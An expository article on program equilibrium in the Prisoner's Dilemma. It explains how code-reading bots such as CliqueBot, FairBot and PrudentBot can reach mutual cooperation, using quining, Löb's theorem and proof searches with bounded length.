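# Program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma: how bots that read each other's code cooperate, and when to cooperate with a known DefectBot

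## The game, the two simplest bots, and programs that read each other

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which players submit computer programs to move for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Much of the literature uses one example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Reading code can change that outcome, because a program can make its move depend on the other program's code.

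In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the familiar story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), which tells this history, also has a second story that is easier to put numbers on. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each decides whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting. If each player values their own cap at 1 point and the other's at 2, the scores are as follows.

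| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | 3 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Any game with T above R above P above S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 against an opponent who cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 against an opponent who defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the opponent does, or in game theorists' terms, it dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from his or her own payoffs, without predicting what the opponent will do. If both players reason this way, they both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player could gain by changing his or her own move alone.

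With these particular numbers the table collapses into one line:

score = 1 + 2 (if the opponent cooperates) − 1 (if the player cooperates)

Each player starts with one cap, loses it by giving it away, and receives two if the other player gives theirs away. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2, no matter what the opponent does. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, sets up the dilemma in the same additive way in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). In his version, each player can raise either their own payoff by 1 or the other player's by 3.

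A Prisoner's Dilemma splits up this way only when T + S equals R + P. If the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the split would fail, because defecting would gain 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The dominance argument still holds, since it uses only the order of the payoffs, but their sizes matter when someone adds up points over many matches.

### CooperateBot and DefectBot

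The simplest programs for this game receive the opponent's source code as input and ignore it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls them CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot always returns "cooperate", and DefectBot always returns "defect".

Two CooperateBots score 2 each, and two DefectBots score 1 each. When CooperateBot meets DefectBot, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3. These are the payoffs of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so players who can choose only between these two programs are still playing that game. Each should submit DefectBot, because it scores one point more than CooperateBot against either opponent.

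### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, asked what happens when programs can be more sophisticated than the two simplest bots. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had both already found cooperation between code-reading programs in the 1980s, according to Oesterheld (2022) in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

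In the program game, each player submits a program. A(B) denotes the move that program A returns when it receives program B's code. If one player submits A and the other submits B, the moves are A(B) and B(A), and the payoff table determines the scores as usual. A may use B's code in any way. For instance, in an example from the AXRP interview, it could cooperate if and only if the fifth character of B is an "a". Programs usually get access to their own code as well, but they don't need it, since a well-known programming trick lets a program reproduce its own text.

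*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes two games, one inside the other. The designers play the outer game by choosing programs, which then play the inner game by cooperating or defecting. Only the designers have anything to gain or lose. A program need not calculate anyone's advantage, and DefectBot does not.

The dominance argument holds in the inner game but fails in the outer one. It compares cooperating with defecting while the opponent's move stays fixed. A designer comparing two programs can hold only the opponent's *program* fixed, and that program may make different moves against different code. Suppose the opponent has submitted CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the code it receives is identical to its own. DefectBot scores 1 against it, while a second copy of CliqueBot scores 2, because cooperating lowers the copy's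 score by 1 but the opponent's cooperation raises it by 2.

People have proposed different uses for this model. Tennenholtz had in mind software agents on the Internet, and his example is two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Critch and colleagues add human institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws. Oesterheld considers the most direct case to be separate parties who deploy AI systems and publish the code.

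### Program equilibrium, and what it leaves open

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the outer game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Two CooperateBots are not a program equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and raise their score from 2 to 3. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, because a player who submits a different program still faces a DefectBot, and so scores 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise, replacing each move with the program that always makes it gives a program equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's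 source code. That access adds cooperative equilibria, such as a pair of CliqueBots, but the definition does not imply that players will reach the better outcome.

The new equilibria are numerous, and some favour one player. Tennenholtz showed that if programs may randomise, equilibria can reach any pair of expected scores that the players could produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least as much as he could guarantee himself whatever the other did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, that guaranteed score is 1. In one equilibrium, the first player's program always cooperates and the second's cooperates three times out of four, for expected scores of 1.5 and 2.25. The first player gets the worse deal, but if he submitted any other program, the second player's program would defect and he would score at most 1. The program game seems to replace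 the problem of how cooperation is possible with the milder problem of which equilibrium the players will reach.

Equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs, but designers also want to know whether a single program is safe to submit when they can't predict its opponent. Barasz and colleagues introduced a second notion to address this. A program X is *unexploitable* if no program Y defects against X while X cooperates with Y, which means that X never scores 0.

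If two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and the only higher score is 3. To get 3, a replacement program would have to defect while its opponent cooperates, but an unexploitable program never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for one of the programs that search for proofs.

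Still, unexploitability is a modest virtue. Even DefectBot has it, because it never cooperates. Being unexploitable limits what a program can lose, but doesn't ensure that it gains anything from cooperation. Any program that cooperates with DefectBot is exploitable by definition, whatever its designer's reason, because DefectBot defects against it. An argument for cooperating with a known DefectBot therefore has to justify giving up unexploitability in return for something else.

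### Why simply running the opponent fails

The first cooperative program most people would think of is probably one that runs the opponent's program on its own code and returns the same result. This copying program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It cooperates only when the opponent's program has just returned "cooperate" against it, so (leaving randomness aside) nobody can exploit it. Unlike CliqueBot, it ignores how the opponent's code is written.

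The copying program fails when it meets another copy of itself. To find the first copy's move, the computer must run the second copy on the first copy's code. The second copy's only instruction is to run the first copy on the second copy's code, which starts the original computation again one level down. This repeats without end, so no level ever returns a move. Barasz and colleagues mention this infinite regress as the reason for seeking an alternative to simulation.

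More computing power would not help, because the rule doesn't determine which move the two copies make. Each would be copying the other correctly if both cooperated, and also if both defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about players who can see each other's intentions, and adds that if one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

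The program game therefore needs a convention for programs that never finish. Tennenholtz used a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld allows a default action, such as defection, for a program that fails to halt. If the default is defection, two copying programs would score 1 each, the same as two DefectBots. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs do not halt against each other, and look for programs that do. In a contest that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, took part in, a bot that ran too long was disqualified. A program can avoid the regress by searching for a proof of what its opponent will do instead of running it, or by running it with a small random chance of stopping at each level.

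### One match, a tournament, and a repeated game

Everything so far concerns a single match in which two programs each make one move, with no later rounds. Two other settings look similar, but results from one setting often do not carry over to another.

In a round-robin tournament every entry plays every other entry in pairs and the points are added up. If the entries read source code, each match is a program game like the one above, and a program still moves once per opponent. What changes is the designer's problem. The opponent is now a whole field of programs, most of them unknown at the time of writing, and what matters is the sum. With n entries there are n − 1 matches for each, and with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 the one-line formula adds up to

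total = (n − 1) + 2 × (opponents that cooperate with the entry) − (opponents the entry cooperates with)

In a field of ten, an entry that cooperates with five opponents and receives cooperation from the same five scores 9 + 10 − 5 = 14. To beat that, DefectBot needs at least three opponents to cooperate with it, since three would give it 15. How many cooperate with it depends on which other bots have entered.

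In a repeated game, the same two players meet for many rounds, and before each round they know all the earlier moves but not each other's code. Cooperation can be worthwhile because a defection today may bring defection tomorrow. In theory, this breaks down if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. An indefinite number of rounds avoids this problem. The program game has no later round in which to punish a defection, so a program instead makes its single move depend on the other program's code.

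A program that reads its opponent's code can find out that the opponent is DefectBot before it moves. In a repeated game, a player sees only a run of defections, which could also come from an opponent that is retaliating or that will cooperate next time. A player who opens with cooperation also loses a point before seeing the first defection.

People have long confused the single game with the repeated one. In Flood and Dresher's experiment, two subjects played a hundred rounds and did not always defect. John Nash commented on their draft that behaviour in the repeated game did not show that defecting in a single game was irrational.

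How a program should play depends on whether its designer wants as many points as possible or first place. These goals differ even in a single match. The gap between the players' scores is 3 points for each cooperation received minus 3 for each cooperation given, so it is zero under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A designer who cared only about beating that one opponent would be indifferent between scoring 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. In a larger field, the extra point also helps a designer who wants first place, because it raises both partners' scores relative to everyone else's.

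In Filan's contest, each participant could submit up to three programs, and there was a betting market on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that he should have submitted two helpers that cooperated with his main program and defected against all others, and bet on the main program. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the main program should defect against its helpers, because it then gets 3 points from each while a rival gets at most 1, a lead of at least 4 points over the two matches. A designer who wanted the largest combined total for all three programs would instead have the main program cooperate with its helpers, since mutual cooperation produces 4 points per match and exploitation only 3.

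## CliqueBot: cooperating only with an exact copy

CliqueBot avoids the infinite regress of two copying programs because it never runs its opponent. It only compares two texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's code):
    if opponent's code = CliqueBot's own code:
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

Both programs' source code is finite, so the comparison always ends, and CliqueBot can choose its move without working out what the opponent's code would do. Barasz and colleagues chose the name because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. Howard (1988) called the same strategy MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

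### How a program can contain its own text

If the game gives each program its own code along with the opponent's, CliqueBot can easily compare the two. If the game supplies only the opponent's code, CliqueBot has to obtain its own code another way. It can't simply store a complete copy of itself in quotation marks, because the program would then have to be longer than itself.

The solution is to store only part of the text and use it twice. Here is an example in English:

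> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole instruction. The quoted part is only about half the text, but it is enough to rebuild all of it. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and they call the technique quining.

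Howard used the technique to recognise a text instead of printing it. He gave one version in plain English and another in the programming language BASIC. The BASIC program has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions as stored data, and the last marks the end. The program first checks the opponent's instructions against its stored lines. It then puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and checks the opponent's data against the result. If everything matches, it prints "Same Program".

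Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that a program of this kind exists for any computable rule. If a rule chooses a move based on a program's own code and its opponent's, some program can follow that rule while receiving only the opponent's code as input. CliqueBot's rule is to cooperate if the two codes are identical. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000) relies on this theorem and notes that infinitely many such programs exist for any one rule. There are therefore infinitely many different CliqueBots, each of which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

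### Why two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and score 2 each. If one player submits any other program instead, the two texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The new program scores 1 if it defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. All of these are less than 2, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz proves the general case in the same way, by showing that a player who switches gets at most P, which is less than R.

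The proof doesn't depend on what the new program does. Even if the program could predict CliqueBot's move perfectly, CliqueBot would still defect. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates too.

Howard gave two replies to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. A program could compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate with programs that share this subroutine but differ in everything else. His algorithm could also produce two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises itself. He contrasted both cases with close relatives who have a common interest. If each player counted the other's points as well as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, one-sided cooperation 3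 and mutual defection 2, so there would be no dilemma. The objection would hold only if the players' interests merged in this way, but the designers of two CliqueBots still count only their own points, and the equilibrium proof relies only on that.

### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

McAfee had the idea first, in an unpublished 1984 article. He expressed it in terms of recursion theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kleene's theorem. Howard came up with the idea independently and learned of McAfee's article only when his own paper was about to go to print.

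Howard was trying to make sense of an argument for cooperating that Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s. Rapoport suggested that two completely rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision. If so, they will get either 2 each or 1 each, so both should cooperate. Howard found this argument strange, and he avoided its assumptions about rationality by replacing the players with programs. He credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players with their code written on their foreheads. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore himself considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

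Howard also worked through a round-robin tournament on paper, with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect. Each MIRROR scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector scores 1 in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9.

Ariel Rubinstein discussed the self-recognising program in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, the study of decision makers with limited reasoning ability. He treated the choice of a program as itself a game, and noted that the same trick can sustain outcomes in other two-player games. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. He also extended the construction to programs that randomise and to games with any number of players, and so proved a general theorem about what such programs can achieve.

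### The folk theorem for program games

In game theory, "folk theorems" are a family of results about repeated games, where the threat of later punishment can sustain many outcomes. Tennenholtz's theorem about the scores that players can reach in a program equilibrium is the counterpart for program games, where a single round is enough because the threat is in the code. With more than two players, each must get at least the score that the others together could hold that player down to.

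To sustain an outcome, all the players submit the same program text. It lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for each player, the moves by which the others can hold that player to the minimum payoff. When the program runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its player's part. If one player has submitted something else, it joins in punishing that player, who then gets no more than the minimum and so gains nothing by switching.

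CliqueBot is the simplest case, in which both parts are "cooperate" and the punishment is "defect". For the lopsided equilibrium with expected scores of 1.5 and 2.25, the first player's program would always cooperate when the texts match, and the second player's would cooperate three times out of four. Neither player can have an expected score below 1 in such an equilibrium, because that player could get at least 1 by switching to DefectBot.

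As Cooper and colleagues point out, the proof relies on comparing texts, which makes these equilibria extremely fragile. With three or more players, one mistyped character ruins the agreed outcome. The other programs punish the player who made the mistake, while that player's program finds no matching text, so it punishes the first other player on its list.

### What one extra space does

In the equilibrium proof, any program whose text differs from CliqueBot's counts as a deviation, even if the only difference is a single space or a comment. Howard was aware that anyone could copy his BASIC program, add some spaces to one line and change the stored copy of that line to match. The new program would recognise its own copies, but it and the original would defect against each other.

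The result is worse if someone adds the spaces but forgets to change the stored copy. The edited program still checks for the original text, so it cooperates with the original, which defects against it and leaves it with a score of 0. It also defects against its own copies. Unlike CliqueBot, this near-copy can be exploited. Nakayama, in the later *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves that for every CliqueBot there is a program with different code that makes exactly the same moves, and therefore cooperates with the original while the original defects.

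Independent authors would be unlikely to write the same text. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the two programs would have defected against each other, even if an interpreter could run both.

In a round robin, the points a CliqueBot loses by defecting against other versions depend on how many entries share its code. Suppose seven of ten entries use one version of CliqueBot and three use another. Each entry in the larger clique scores 2 against each of its six copies and 1 against each of the three outsiders, for a total of 15. Each entry in the smaller clique scores 2 against each of its two copies and 1 against each of the other seven, for a total of 11. In general, an entry from a clique of k programs in a field of n scores n + k − 2.

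| Field of ten CliqueBots | Score of each entry |
|---|---|
| All ten with the same text | 18 |
| Seven with one text, three with another | 15 in the larger clique, 11 in the smaller |
| Five with one text, five with another | 13 |
| Ten different texts | 9 |

With the seven-three split, 21 matches pair programs from different cliques. Each of these matches produces 2 points instead of the 4 that mutual cooperation would have produced, so the field loses 42 points in all. Members of the smaller clique lose 7 points each, compared with 3 for members of the larger one. When all ten source texts differ, every match ends in mutual defection, and the entries do no better than ten DefectBots.

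If one of the three designers in the smaller clique submitted the larger clique's text instead, that entry's score would rise from 11 to 16. But the designer would have to know the exact text before the tournament starts, so designers must solve most of the cooperation problem before any program runs.

### Lists and families of approved programs

A natural repair is to give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, limited to those that will cooperate in return. If the designers of the two cliques had listed each other's programs, all ten entries in the example would have scored 18. Two programs can't each contain the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other, but Howard's P and Q get around this with a version of the quining trick.

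The list can't deal with a program that its designer did not anticipate. Barasz and colleagues call the approach brittle because it takes the set of cooperators as given. Lists are also awkward to update. The list is part of the program's text, so adding a newcomer changes that text, and any program that lists only the old version will defect against the new one.

A list also doesn't help everyone equally. Howard imagines one program on a fast computer that predicts each opponent's move and copies it. The designers of several slower programs know its text in advance, so they make their programs cooperate only with it and with their own copies. The fast program does best because every other program cooperates with it, while slower programs of different types still defect against each other.

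Nakayama replaces the list with a rule. His "kin-recognition player" cooperates with every program that descends from a common ancestor, for example by adding instructions that do nothing. Such a family can be infinite. The rule needs a test of kinship that always finishes, and the families must not overlap unless one lies inside the other, so that any two relatives of the same program are also relatives of each other. Under these conditions, all members of a family cooperate with one another, even if their code differs by an extra space or comment of an approved kind.

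Different families still defect against each other, and there is a limit to how far anyone can widen the rule. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A bot therefore can't recognise every program that behaves in the same way, however it is written, and Nakayama's programs can't be extended to recognise the members of every other family. Without a procedure that works for every opponent, a program can still look for a proof about the one it faces and defect if it finds none. This is how FairBot cooperates with programs whose text its designer has never seen.

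## FairBot and PrudentBot: cooperating on proof

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

```
FairBot(opponent's code):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard system of axioms and rules for proving facts about whole numbers. Logicians can also use it to reason about programs by assigning a number to every text, including every program and proof. The claim that one program cooperates with another then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. The statement that FairBot tries to prove mentions FairBot itself, so FairBot uses quining to refer to its own source code, as CliqueBot does.

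FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whose only instruction is to cooperate, because there is a short proof that it does. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which never cooperates, and against CliqueBot, which defects because FairBot's text differs from its own. In both cases, there is no proof that the opponent cooperates. These results assume that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Under the same assumption, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too.

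### Two FairBots

The outcome is much harder to see when two FairBots play each other. Each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. Proving that one cooperates would seem to require proving that the other does, which would require a proof about the first, and so on without end. On this reasoning, both searches fail and both programs defect.

Nearly everyone who meets the question reasons this way. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried it without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later put it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection. (Both audiences heard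 about a FairBot with a very high limit on the length of the proofs it considers.)

The two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues later published his proof.

### Löb's theorem

The proof rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for the statement "PA proves P", and let the arrow mean "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

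> If PA proves "□P → P", then PA proves P.

The statement "□P → P" means that if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this statement only for those P that it also proves, though one might expect it to do so for every P. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is false. It still seems safe to say that if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove this implication, it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and so prove something false.

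The usual proof of the theorem, which Critch and colleagues outline in words, uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves Ψ, then P is true." Such sentences exist for much the same reason that quines do. Now suppose PA proves "□P → P".

1. Any proof of Ψ would lead to a proof of P. Ψ states "□Ψ → P", and PA can confirm □Ψ by checking the proof of Ψ. Together these give P.
2. PA can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "□Ψ → □P". Combined with "□P → P", this gives "□Ψ → P".
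3. "□Ψ → P" is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Because PA has proved Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and with "□Ψ → P" it proves P.

The argument is finite. One self-referring sentence does the work for which the intuitive reasoning needed an endless chain of proofs inside proofs.

### The cooperation proof, line by line

Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA can prove each of the following lines.

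1. □B → A, and □A → B. This is simply what the two programs' code does. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 2 cooperates, and the other way round.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements is also a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

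Line 5 means that PA proves that both programs cooperate. The proofs that the two FairBots search for therefore exist, so each program finds the one it needs and cooperates. The argument doesn't rely on assuming that either of them cooperates.

If two identical FairBots meet, the proof is shorter, because their code gives "□A → A" directly and Löb's theorem then gives A. The longer proof also works for FairBots whose code differs. They could be written in different programming languages, for example, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs needn't even use the same axioms, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common core that is strong enough for the argument above. One FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom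 that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the two programs still cooperate.

The wording of an opponent's code also makes no difference to any of the programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how the opponent acts against it and against certain simpler programs. If PA proves that two opponents make the same moves against every program, a modal agent makes the same move against both. An extra space or comment in the opponent's code therefore doesn't change FairBot's move. CliqueBot, which does react to an extra space, is not a modal agent.

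### Why the circle does not end in defection

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem shows that this proof exists when two FairBots play each other, so they cannot both defect, as two copying programs could.

Barasz and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the fact that FairBot needs a positive reason to cooperate and defects by default. A branch of logic called Kripke semantics gives a mechanical way to see this, and two of them used it to write a computer program that works out the moves of any two modal agents. The calculation goes through a series of levels. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every lower level. Everything counts as provable at level 0 because there are no lower levels. The moves eventually stop changing, and those are the moves the agents actually make.

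At level 0, every statement counts as provable, so two FairBots both cooperate. At level 1, each counts as having a proof that the other cooperates, because the other cooperated at level 0. The same happens at every later level, so the result is mutual cooperation. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, since even "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable there. But DefectBot defects at every level, so FairBot defects against it from level 1 onwards.

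### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

FairBot scores 2 against CooperateBot and could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this FairBot's main fault. They also raise the objection that cooperating with a program that trusts you blindly seems virtuous. They reply that people too easily think of programs as persons, and they offer a deliberately silly example.

Suppose you have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and not infect your friends. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where there would be a small chance of it causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses hardly ever do this, and your decision has no effect on whether they do. The situation can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by going out and spreading it in return for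 its not having made them sicker.

They add that the conclusion would change in two cases. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutated accordingly, negotiating with it would make sense. And if you cared about the virus roughly as much as you care about your friends' health, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example is persuasive about viruses, but a CooperateBot in a program game usually has a human designer. That designer's score drops from 2 to 0 when the opponent defects, and the players' combined score drops from 4 to 3. These losses are probably why exploitation feels wrong. The point about payoffs still answers the worry, at least within the game, because a player's payoffs in a true Prisoner's Dilemma already reflect how much they care about the other's loss.

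A more practical worry is that other programs may also read the code. Defecting against CooperateBot gains a point in that match, but it could lose more points in other matches if another entry bases its move on how its opponent treats CooperateBot.

### PrudentBot

To exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot, a program has to tell them apart, which is difficult because both cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can do this by considering only how the opponent acts towards that agent.

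Suppose X is such a program, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that X cooperates. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X takes nothing else into account, it can't distinguish the two opponents and cooperates with both.

The way out is to ask how the opponent would treat somebody else. PrudentBot asks about DefectBot:

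```
PrudentBot(opponent's code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

The second condition is a third-party test, in which a program decides how to treat an opponent based on how that opponent would treat some other program. DefectBot is a good third party because a program that cooperates with it gets nothing back. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot anyway, which shows that its cooperation doesn't depend on what it receives. FairBot passes the test because it defects against DefectBot.

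PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which FairBot does only when its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would contradict itself. Proving that FairBot's search fails therefore requires proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove this unless it is inconsistent, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

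If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, neither FairBot nor another PrudentBot would pass the test, and PrudentBot would defect against both. The second condition could instead use a system stronger than PA+1, such as PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, or PA+3, which does the same for PA+2. This would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. It would remain unexploitable, because that depends only on the first condition.

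When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the second condition holds, and the rest of PrudentBot's rule is the same as FairBot's. The five-line proof therefore still works, and both cooperate. The same is true of two PrudentBots. The table below shows all the results for the five programs introduced so far, with unlimited proof searches. Each entry is the score of the program named on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
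|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A score of 2 means both programs cooperated, and 1 means both defected. In a round robin with one entry of each kind, PrudentBot comes first with 7 points. DefectBot, CliqueBot and FairBot get 6 each, and CooperateBot gets 2. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot comes entirely from exploiting CooperateBot. Without CooperateBot, PrudentBot and FairBot tie at 4 points, and DefectBot and CliqueBot get 3 each.

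Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could also make it harder for DefectBots to survive. In a population where successful programs spread, PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots, leaving DefectBots with no programs to exploit.

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent, and no program could be. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal among modal agents, but found counterexamples there too. One is TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore punishes programs for defecting against DefectBot, which is what PrudentBot requires of its opponents. They thought it unlikely that anyone would encounter a TrollBot that hadn't been built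 on purpose.

### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot as described so far would not work in practice, because when there is no proof to find, its unlimited search never ends and it never gets to defect. Barasz and colleagues treated their bots as formulas of arithmetic, and said that versions with suitably limited searches would behave the same way.

DupocBot is FairBot with such a limit. The name, from Critch and colleagues, stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

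```
DupocBot with limit k (opponent's code):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves "the opponent cooperates with this DupocBot":
            return cooperate
    return defect
```

This program always finishes. If k is very small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof is short enough. When k is large, Löb's original theorem doesn't help, because it guarantees only that a proof exists, and DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters.

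Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. To apply this, let p(k) be "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The condition therefore holds, so the two programs cooperate once k is large enough.

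A proof about searches through all texts of up to k characters can itself fit into k characters because it doesn't go through the texts one by one. It only has to mention the number k, which takes few characters to write. Raising the limit from a million to a billion characters gives DupocBot a thousand times as much room for a proof, but makes k only three digits longer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for their own proof system, but they don't calculate it.

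The result extends beyond copies of one program. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it always cooperates when there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The function G allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once their proof-length limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Critch and colleagues also describe a variant that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. With *q* at 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

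Unlike CooperateBot, DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify within the limit that its opponent will cooperate. It therefore defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write code that others can understand.

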